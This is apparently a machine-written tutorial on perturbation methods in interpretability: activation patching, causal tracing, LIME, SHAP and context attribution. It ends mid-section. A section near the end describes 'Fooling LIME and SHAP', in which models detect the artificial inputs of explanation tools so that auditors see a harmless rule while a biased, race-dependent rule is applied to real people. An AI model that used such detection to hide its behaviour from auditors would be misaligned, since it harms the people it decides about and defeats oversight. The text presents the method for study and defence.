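# Explaining model behaviour by perturbing inputs and internal activations

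## What a perturbation experiment measures

A perturbation experiment changes part of a neural network's input, or some of the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Researchers then compare the result with that of an unaltered run. The difference is evidence of what the altered part does. Researchers need such experiments because they can read every number in a trained network and still not know what the numbers are for. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what trained models have learned and why they behave as they do. Experiments on internal numbers belong to the branch called mechanistic interpretability.

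An early experiment, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered one part of a picture at a time with a grey square and monitored an image classifier's output, to find out whether the classifier was responding to the object or its surroundings. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) explains as a local surrogate. LIME makes many altered copies of one input and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Both methods change only the input. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined the inside of language models, using a statistical method that measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example,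 if a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the method can measure how much of the drug's effect on their health comes through the aspirin. In the paper, an edit to the prompt corresponds to the drug and a part of the network to the aspirin. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which adds random noise to the words naming a subject, such as "The Space Needle", and then restores internal vectors one at a time to see which of them bring back the answer "Seattle".

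### From tokens to logits

Most of this work now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum. Each layer takes the current sum as input and adds two vectors to it, one from its attention heads and one from its multilayer perceptron (MLP):

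h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream after layer l. It equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

An attention head moves information between positions. To update a position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, based on how well a "query" vector at the current position matches a "key" vector at each of these positions. The weights sum to one. The head then uses them to average the positions' "value" vectors, multiplies the average by a matrix and adds the product to the stream. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up.

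The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and passes each number through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry in this longer list is a neuron. A second matrix converts the list back into a vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

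This design suits perturbation experiments because each head and each MLP adds its own term to a sum, so a researcher can alter one term without changing the others. The separation is imperfect because transformers also rescale the stream at each layer by an amount that depends on the whole vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves this step out of its equations as a reasonable approximation.

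### Effect and gradient

Call the vector of numbers that some part of the network computes on a given input its activation, a. The part itself, whether a neuron, a head or a whole layer's output, is the component. Let M(a) be a single number read from the output, the output score, as a function of that activation when everything downstream runs normally. If a researcher adds a change d to the activation, the effect is

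M(a + d) − M(a)

The formula also covers replacement. Replacing the activation a with a vector r means choosing d = r − a, and setting the component to zero means choosing d = −a. For a change to the input, d is the new input minus the original. Each effect is specific to one input, one change and one score, so a different d may produce a different effect for the same component.

The gradient of M at a lists the rate at which M changes with each number in a. Multiplying each rate by the matching number in d and summing the products predicts the effect of a very small change d. The prediction can fail for a larger change because the slope may differ away from a. For example, a ReLU neuron with an input of −1 has zero output and zero gradient, but adding 3 to the input raises the output to 2.

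Vig and colleagues measured how changing a word in a prompt affects the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to pronouns. After "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Because such ratios vary widely from prompt to prompt, the researchers reported the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6, instead of the difference. This is the total effect of the edit. To find how much of it passes through a particular neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave that neuron the value it has when the prompt contains "man". The resulting change is the indirect effect. To find the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" in the prompt but held the neuron at its "nurse" value. The same procedure works for attention heads. On a set of sentences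 with ambiguous pronouns, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

### The indirect object identification task

A large share of the evidence about these methods comes from one sentence pattern. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", a competent reader continues with "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification and studied it in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main output score was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

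The logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task is only about 80%. The 99.3% and 80% figures are probably compatible, since the logit difference compares only the two names and accuracy presumably requires the right name to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

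Researchers like the task because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues found heads that roughly carry out these steps. At the second "Mary", some heads place most of their attention weight on the first "Mary" and add a signal that the name has been repeated. Another group moves this signal to the end of the prompt, where it reduces the attention weight that a third group, the name mover heads, gives to "Mary". The name mover heads then copy "John" to the output.

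Wang and colleagues call a set of 26 attention heads, including some supporting groups, the circuit for the task. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, together with the connections between them, that researchers claim is responsible for a given behaviour. They test the claim by disabling the components outside the circuit. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with average values, the 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. They left the MLP layers running normally, so the figure applies only to the attention heads.

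If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, then repeating the right name as well should make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence that did this, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. The wrong name had the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. As a control, they inserted a sentence that repeated the giver's name instead. The logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, so the extra length did not cause the drop.

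GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its circuits may not appear in other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that act directly on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names.

### Dependence, sufficiency and information

Researchers put three different questions to a component with perturbations, and published results are easy to misread when the question goes unstated.

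A perturbation experiment can test whether the output depends on a component. A researcher starts with a normal run and ablates the component, which means replacing its activation to remove the information it carries about the input. A large drop in the score shows dependence, but the absence of a drop doesn't show that the component plays no role. Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, and the model still did the task well except when they ablated the first layer. When they ablated all the MLP layers after the first together, the model could not do the task at all.

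A perturbation experiment can also test whether a component is enough to restore a behaviour. The researcher starts from a run in which the behaviour is broken and puts back one activation from a normal run. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that noise on the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct fact by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at a single place, layer 15 at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The restored vector includes everything the earlier layers had added at that position, so the result does not show that layer 15's own computation caused the recovery.

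In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call a component "necessary to maintain" a behaviour if breaking it disrupts the behaviour, and "sufficient to restore" the behaviour if repairing it brings the behaviour back. They stress that neither property implies the other. Suppose the output is right only when components A and B both work. Each is necessary, because breaking either one makes the output wrong, but neither is sufficient, because repairing only one when both are broken doesn't correct the output. If A or B alone is enough, repairing either one corrects the output, so each is sufficient, but breaking only one has no effect, so neither is necessary.

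The choice of replacement activations determines what an experiment can show about the information a component carries. To find where a model handles the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest taking activations from different second prompts. Activations from "The Louvre is in" change only the landmark, so they identify the components that deal with the landmark. Activations from an Italian version of the original sentence identify the components that register the language. Neither swap would reveal a component that only registers that the sentence is about a location, because the original and replacement prompts share that property.

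In the Mary and John task, two replacement prompts can separate a name from its position. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to", the right answer changes from "John" to "Mary" and moves from second place to first. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the apple to", the answer changes to "Mary" but stays in second place. A component that carries only the position should matter for the first replacement but not the second. Wang and colleagues tested the heads that detect the repeated name in this way. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with different position information lowered the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop caused by replacing the next group of heads' outputs. When the names differed but the positions stayed the same, the figure was below 8%. So these heads pass on the position where the repeated name first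 appeared, with almost no information about which name it was.

### Why decoding is not enough

An easier way to find out what an activation contains is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from it, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the rest of the network may not use it. Suppose a model records grammatical number along a direction u in its activations, and later layers don't use that direction. A probe that measures how far an activation a points along u will always be right. But M(a + cu) = M(a) for any amount c, so changing the recorded number has no effect.

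The linear probe in this example detects a feature the model does not use. This contradicts a common belief, noted in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that linear probes reveal features the model uses because they are so simple. A simple probe can also score well without finding anything general, by memorising which words have which label. Researchers check for this by training probes on randomly assigned labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains.

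Experiments support this argument. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports tests on synthetic data in which probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise and so could not have helped the model with its task. In larger models, the gap between what can be decoded and what the model uses varies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares four models in which linear methods could recover the category a concept belongs to. Changing the activation along the recovered directions had a fair amount of influence on the predicted words in two Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, but often had little in Qwen3 14B.

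In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to continue strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, but ablating the directions the probe had found did not lower accuracy. Blocking the attention connection from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a randomly chosen connection lowered it by 0.014.

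Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys of the attention head and found that the head uses the depth and distance directions to compute where to attend. The earlier ablation showed only that the model could manage without those directions in the residual stream, so it did not establish that the model never used them.

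## Removing parts of the input

The simplest perturbation experiments change only the network's input. Researchers can run them on any model they can query, including commercial systems whose internal activations they can't access. Most try to remove part of the input, such as a patch of an image, a word or a patient's age, and measure its influence by the drop in the output score. But few networks accept an input with a gap, so the experimenter usually has to fill it, and the filling can affect the output as much as the removal does.

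*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods that explain models by removing features. It describes each method by three choices: how it removes a feature, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the effects. A method might replace a feature with zero, measure the probability of the predicted class, and remove one feature at a time. Another might blur the feature, measure the model's error over a whole dataset, or search for the smallest set of features that keeps the score high. In the longer *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the same researchers combined these interchangeable choices to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

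These differences help explain why methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods that make different choices measure different quantities, so they can disagree without either being wrong.

### Summarising the effects of two words

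Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a film review is positive. Its estimate is 0.9 when the review contains both "brilliant" and "moving", 0.6 with only "brilliant", 0.5 with only "moving", and 0.1 with neither.

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time from the full review. Removing "brilliant" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5, an effect of 0.4, and removing "moving" lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6, an effect of 0.3. These effects add up to 0.7, but removing both words lowers the score by 0.8. The sum is smaller because the words partly duplicate each other. "Brilliant" adds 0.5 to a review with neither word but only 0.4 to one that already contains "moving".

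The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages over these cases. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in S are present. Take every order in which the features could be added, and let S be the set that comes before feature i. The Shapley value of i is then the average over all orders of

v(S with i) − v(S)

Two words have two possible orders, so "brilliant" gets an average of (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45 and "moving" gets (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35, which sum to 0.8. The difference from leave-one-out is larger when either word alone is enough for a high score. If the score were 0.9 with one word or both and 0.1 with neither, leave-one-out would give both words zero, while each Shapley value would be 0.4.

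Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting a word from this review, so it is the better choice for predicting what that edit would do. A Shapley value is a word's share of the total, which may not match the effect of any single edit. However, leave-one-out can miss redundant words when the aim is to find every word that could have supported the prediction.

### Procedures and costs for images

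The grey-square experiment of 2013, usually called occlusion, is leave-one-out for images. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so the procedure needs one run for each square, plus one for the original.

For images, LIME makes each altered copy by replacing a random selection of regions with a default colour. Each region's score is its coefficient in LIME's linear model. An unweighted linear fit to the four film-review scores gives coefficients of 0.45 and 0.35 and a constant of 0.125, with an error of 0.025 on each score. These coefficients match the Shapley values because there are only two features. With more features, the coefficients depend on how much weight each altered copy receives and may differ from the Shapley values.

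KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. It also makes the linear model exactly match the scores of the full and the empty input. Computing Shapley values directly requires a score for every subset of features. Because 196 squares have 2^196 subsets, in practice KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

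RISE covers the image with random patterns and averages the patterns, weighting each by the score it produced. A pixel's value is in effect the mean score over the runs in which it was visible. In the film review, this mean would be 0.75 for "brilliant" and 0.70 for "moving". The ranking is the same as before, but the numbers no longer measure each word's effect, because RISE doesn't subtract the mean score when the word is absent. Random sampling also adds noise, and halving the noise takes about four times as many runs.

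Other methods search for an informative mask. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, describe an earlier method, meaningful perturbations, that looks for the mask m with the highest value of

score(m) − λ · size(m) − β · roughness(m)

The mask keeps some pixels and blurs the rest. The first term rewards masks that preserve the score, and the other two penalise large masks and ragged ones. Without such restrictions, the search tends to find odd patterns that trigger errors in the network and reveal little about how it normally works. But the three terms have no common unit, and there is no clear way to compare the masks that different values of λ and β give.

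Fong and colleagues therefore fix the mask's area and allow only smooth masks, so the search only has to maximise the score. They repeat this for several areas and report the smallest mask that keeps the score above a chosen threshold, which they call an extremal perturbation. Each mask takes 1,600 optimisation steps, so the six areas they tried take 9,600 steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network. In one picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the whole image did. The blurred part may have contained distractions, or the search may have found a shape that happens to raise the score, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

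All six methods below measure the model's prediction for a single input.

| Method | Replacement for the removed part | Summary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros or grey | Drop in score for each part | One run per part |
| LIME (images) | Default colour | Coefficients of a weighted linear model | One run per sampled mask |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other inputs | Estimated Shapley values | One run per sampled subset and replacement |
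| RISE | Zeros | Mean score when the part is visible | One run per random mask |
| Meaningful perturbations | Blur | Small region whose removal lowers the score, or whose preservation keeps it high | One forward and backward pass per step |
| Extremal perturbations | Blur | Best region of a fixed area | 1,600 steps per area |

### Correlated features

Zeros and grey squares are arbitrary, so many methods average the output over several plausible replacements. They can draw these in two ways. Marginal replacement takes the missing values from the data without regard to the features that remain. Conditional replacement takes them only from cases that match the remaining features. In symbols, if f is the model, x the input and X a random input from the data, the two versions of v(S) are

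marginal: the average of f(x_S, X_rest)

conditional: the average of f(X), given that X_S = x_S

As Sarpong and Commey note, the two agree only when the features are independent.

Suppose a model has two features that are each 0 or 1 equally often and have the same value in 90% of cases. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second, and both are 1 in the input being explained. With both features removed, the average output is 0.5. With only the first removed, marginal replacement still gives 0.5, because it draws the first feature independently of the second. Conditional replacement gives 0.9, because the first feature is 1 in 90% of the cases where the second is 1. The marginal Shapley values are 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second, while the conditional ones are 0.3 and 0.2.

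So conditional replacement gives credit to a feature that the model never uses. A probe can mislead in the same way by finding information that the model doesn't use. Marginal replacement avoids this error but produces unusual inputs. When it keeps the first feature at 1 and redraws the second, half the resulting inputs have the pair (1, 0), which makes up only 5% of the data. This is harmless if the model doesn't use the second feature, but a neural network might behave unpredictably on combinations that were rare or absent in its training data.

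In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues argue for the conditional version, which they say is the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This is a good reason to use it to measure how much information features carry about the prediction, but a weaker reason to use it to learn which inputs the model depends on. Conditional averages are also hard to estimate when there are many features. Researchers face the same choice of version when they replace internal activations.

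### Deleting passages from a prompt

Removal seems easier with text, since a researcher can delete a sentence and run the model on what remains. One common use is context attribution, which means finding the passages of a long prompt that led a language model to its answer. The researcher keeps the answer fixed and scores each shortened prompt by the probability that the model would produce that answer from it.

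Leave-one-out needs one run per passage. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) needs fewer, using a method close to LIME. It keeps or deletes each sentence with equal probability, runs the model, and converts the probability p of the original answer to log(p/(1 − p)), which suits linear regression better because it has no upper or lower limit. After several such runs, it fits a linear model with one weight per sentence, using LASSO, which penalises the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero. This works with few runs because most answers depend on only a handful of sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

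The researchers tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the answer became. They also checked whether ContextCite's weights predicted the effects of new random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all the alternatives, including leave-one-out. The model's attention weights did almost as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also ranked planted malicious instructions as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

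The test with random deletions favours ContextCite, which fits its weights to deletions of the same kind. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) makes this point and adds a test based on whether the model still answers correctly. On that test, another method, TracLLM, identified the important passages best in seven of nine comparisons. The results also hint that linear models like ContextCite's are less accurate when an answer depends on several documents. For Llama 3 8B, the correlation between ContextCite's predictions and the measured effects was 0.97 on TyDi QA, where each question concerns one article, and 0.87 on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several documents.

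Other researchers have varied the replacement and the score. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares two methods that replace each sentence with end-of-sequence tokens. One measures the drop in the answer's log-probability, and the other measures the change in the model's whole distribution over next tokens. The second can detect a passage that changes the probabilities of other words even when the chosen word stays equally likely. A third method uses another language model to write the replacement text, so that the prompt still looks natural.

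Long prompts still require a lot of computation. According to *AttnTrace* (2025), TracLLM, a method designed for long contexts, takes hundreds of seconds to trace one response. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out by testing large blocks of text before smaller ones and by using a smaller model to rule out unpromising passages. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the results of earlier deletions to choose the next ones.

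Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate every leave-one-out effect with a number of model evaluations that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. They make deletion gradual by giving each passage i a weight w(i) between 0 and 1, which reduces how much the model can attend to that passage. Setting w(i) = 1 is equivalent to deleting it. The score is then a smooth function of the weights, and one backward pass gives its slope for every passage.

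The slopes don't capture curvature. Suppose the curved part of the score is the sum of A(i,j)·w(i)·w(j) over all pairs of passages. Deleting passage i alone adds A(i,i), so only the diagonal of the matrix A matters. Liaw and colleagues pick a random vector g and compute how the slopes change in that direction, which gives the product Ag without computing A. Entry i of this product is the sum over j of A(i,j)·g(j). When they multiply that entry by g(i) and average over many random vectors, the terms from other passages cancel, leaving an estimate of A(i,i). The same idea extends to higher orders.

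For an error of ε, the method needs a number of evaluations proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee depends on the higher-order terms shrinking fast enough. Each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary run because it computes several orders of derivatives. Their only experiment with a language model used a 12-paragraph prompt and a one-billion-parameter model. The terms shrank over the first four orders, but Liaw and colleagues note that deleting each paragraph separately may be faster with so few paragraphs.

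Even with a more accurate estimate of a deletion's effect, it can be unclear what a small effect means. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then gave them prompts with six relevant passages each, three from that collection and three from other documents. They measured how closely each method's ranking of the passages after fine-tuning matched its ranking before, with 1 meaning the rankings were identical. The scores for four methods ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. For ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all use the answer's probability, the passages' scores generally fell after fine-tuning. When the methods were used to identify which passages the model had already learned, the best was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

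Trinh and colleagues call these attributions unfaithful, but the scores may correctly measure the effect of deleting a passage, which should be smaller when the model can answer from memory. It would be a mistake to treat a low score as proof that the passage was irrelevant, for example when deciding which documents to cite.

### Missingness bias

Images have no obvious equivalent of deleting a sentence. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the results. As they blacked out more patches, the classifier increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", which fit the pattern of black squares better than the visible part of the photograph. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, most predictions had little to do with its content. The prediction often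 changed even when they covered the least relevant patches first.

Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out other parts of the scan and left the tumour in full view. An occlusion experiment would give those irrelevant parts credit for the diagnosis.

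To measure the bias, researchers compare how often the model predicts each class on ordinary and on masked inputs. If p(k) is the share of ordinary inputs that the model assigns to class k, and q(k) the share of masked ones, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

Σ q(k) · log(q(k)/p(k))

where the sum runs over the classes. It is zero when the shares are equal. If a model calls half of all ordinary scans healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8·log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

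This measure compares only class totals, so it is zero for a model that mistakes as many tumours for healthy tissue as healthy samples for tumours. It can also be high for a model that behaves sensibly. When a mask covers the whole image, all inputs look the same and must get the same answer, so with two equally common classes the bias is log 2, about 0.69, however good the model is.

The bias makes explanations less reliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50, using eight colours to fill the hidden regions. The regions LIME ranked highest with one colour overlapped with those it ranked highest with another hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. They also removed the top-ranked regions to see how quickly the prediction changed, which is a standard test of an explanation. On ResNet-50, LIME's ranking did no better than a random one, because masking almost any region changed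 the prediction.

Vision transformers can avoid this problem. They cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, so a researcher can drop a region's tokens without replacing them. In the experiments of Jain and colleagues, a vision transformer treated this way usually kept its original answer or gave a related one, and LIME's ranking clearly beat a random one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues found less benefit when they made a vision transformer ignore the masked patches. On one of their imaging datasets, this lowered the bias only from 0.170 to 0.150.

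### Correcting the output, retraining and infilling

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its output. Their method, MCal, takes the list of logits z that the model produces for a masked input and replaces it with

Wz + b

where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. If masking always adds 2 to the logit for "healthy", for instance, a constant of −2 for that class removes the error. The researchers fit W and b so that the corrected answer on a masked input matches the model's own answer on the original. This is a convex problem, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. For a task with four classes, the correction has 20 parameters. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, they fit a separate correction for each level of masking.

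MCal was tested on eight medical datasets: three of images, two of examination questions and three of tables. On the imaging dataset where ignoring the patches helped little, MCal lowered the bias from 0.170 to 0.0088, while filling the gaps with the average colour lowered it only to 0.097. Retraining the model on masked inputs did better still on brain scans, with a remaining bias of 0.00067, but left a bias of 0.170 on one set of examination questions. MCal often beat retraining, but the comparison favours MCal because it used a separate correction for each level of masking, while the retrained model had to handle every level at once. When MCal used a single correction for all levels, it usually did worse than retraining.

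Masking inputs can also make a model overconfident or underconfident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured how miscalibrated models are under the perturbations that explanation methods use. They correct the miscalibration by dividing all the logits by a temperature T. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the model is 98% confident, and T = 2 reduces this to 88%. Their method, ReCalX, fits a different temperature for each level of masking, using 200 validation examples with ten masked versions of each per level.

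For ResNet-50 on images with blacked-out regions, ReCalX lowered the largest calibration error from 0.418 to 0.013. For a vision transformer, an ordinary temperature fitted only on complete images raised the largest error from 0.262 to 0.306, while ReCalX lowered it to 0.008. ReCalX also made explanations more stable. When the researchers altered images slightly, the average change in KernelSHAP's explanations for another classifier, DenseNet121, fell from 1.465 to 1.125.

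The two corrections fix different problems. Dividing the logits by a temperature never changes which class has the highest logit, so it cannot reduce the KL measure of missingness bias, which counts only the top class. MCal is the stronger correction because it can change the top class, but the resulting explanation describes the model and the correction together. Sridhar and colleagues report that accuracy on complete inputs did not fall.

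It is harder to show that either correction makes explanations more accurate. Sridhar and colleagues found that, on brain scans, the regions LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved more of the corrected model's confidence than of the original model's. But this test also uses masked inputs, so the score could improve because the corrected model handles them better, even if the ranking is no better. Decker and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting the top-ranked features from the data and training a new model. On an electricity dataset, deleting the top three features raised the error by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original ranking. This is better evidence, but retraining shows which features are useful for the task, and the original model may have relied on others.

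Decker and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far poor calibration can distort the explanation of a single prediction, but the bound is too loose to be useful. It holds with probability 1 − δ and includes the term √(8·log(1/δ)), which is about 4.9 at 95% probability. The bound applies to the mean squared error of the feature scores, which cannot exceed 4 anyway when the scores are Shapley values of a probability.

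Retraining and generative infilling both try to keep masked inputs from being unusual for the model. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing, and its predictions then changed much less under masking. But retraining takes a lot of compute, needs access to the model's weights, and produces a new model that may not use the same evidence as the one under study. Infilling leaves the model unchanged and uses a second, generative model to fill the gap with plausible image content or text. It approximates conditional replacement and shares its main difficulty. If the generator can predict the missing part from its surroundings, it may restore the evidence, and an important feature will then seem to have no effect.

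Correcting the output takes much less compute than either, but it requires the model's logits or probabilities, which some commercial systems do not provide. MCal can also overfit when there are many classes, as in a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

Missingness bias arises by accident, but a dishonest developer can exploit the same weakness deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that combine a biased rule, a harmless rule, and a detector trained to recognise the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The classifier applies the biased rule, which may depend on a person's race, to inputs that look real, and the harmless rule to those that look artificial.

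The classifier therefore applies the biased rule to everyone who is subject to its decisions. When an auditor runs LIME or SHAP, nearly all the inputs are artificial, so the classifier mostly applies the harmless rule and the explanation points to an innocent feature. One of the datasets was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. *SHLIME* (2025), a later attempt at a defence, reuses the same example.

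The attack depends on detecting altered inputs. Marginal replacement makes them easy to detect when features are strongly correlated, because it creates many combinations that never occur in real data. Realistic replacements are harder to detect, so an auditor who suspects deception has a reason to use conditional replacement or infilling, despite their tendency to attribute importance to features the model doesn't use. The corrections proposed by Sridhar and Decker and their colleagues would not help, because both adjust the model's outputs on altered inputs, and in this attack those outputs don't come from the rule the model applies to real inputs.

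## Replacing an internal activation and scoring the output

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can keep the prompt fixed and replace one activation partway through a run. Activation patching replaces it with the same component's activation on another prompt. The model therefore computes the replacement itself, although it may not fit the activations around it. Some papers call the method causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

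### Activation patching step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with two landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should continue with "Paris". The contrast prompt is "The Colosseum is in", where the answer is "Rome". The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a clean prompt and a contrast prompt that differ in one detail, and choose an output score, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
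2. Run the model on the clean prompt, record the score and store the activations.
3. Run the model on the contrast prompt and record the score.
4. Run the model on the contrast prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored activation of the same component at the same position.
5. Let the model recompute everything that depends on the replaced activation, and record the new score.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every component and position of interest, and then the whole procedure for other pairs of prompts.

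The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions match. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters handle damaged prompts. They could patch only the prompts with replaced or misspelled words, because deleting words or inserting sentences shifts all the later tokens. Researchers repeat the test at many positions because the positions that matter can change from layer to layer. In this study, restoring activations at the damaged words had the largest effect in the early layers. In later layers the undamaged positions mattered more, and by the end almost the whole effect was at the final token.

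In many current models, several attention heads share the same keys and values, so replacing a key or a value would alter more than one head. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by replacing each head's own output. It also uses two controls, one that takes the replacement from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and one that patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the proposed circuit. A patch's effect counts as evidence for the circuit only if it is larger than the effects of both controls.

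Each patch requires another run of the model. Testing each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs. Models have far more neurons than heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At ten runs a second, testing them all would take about eight and a half years for one pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore use gradients to find promising components and patch only those.

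### Noising and denoising

The procedure above is denoising, which puts clean activations into a contrast run to find which are sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Noising puts contrast activations into a clean run to find which clean activations are necessary to maintain that behaviour. The two methods can rank components differently when the components depend on each other.

Swapping an activation between runs on two prompts misses whatever the prompts have in common. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes an extreme case, an activation that has the same value for every input. Swapping it has no effect, but adding a vector to it may change the output a great deal.

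### Choosing what to replace

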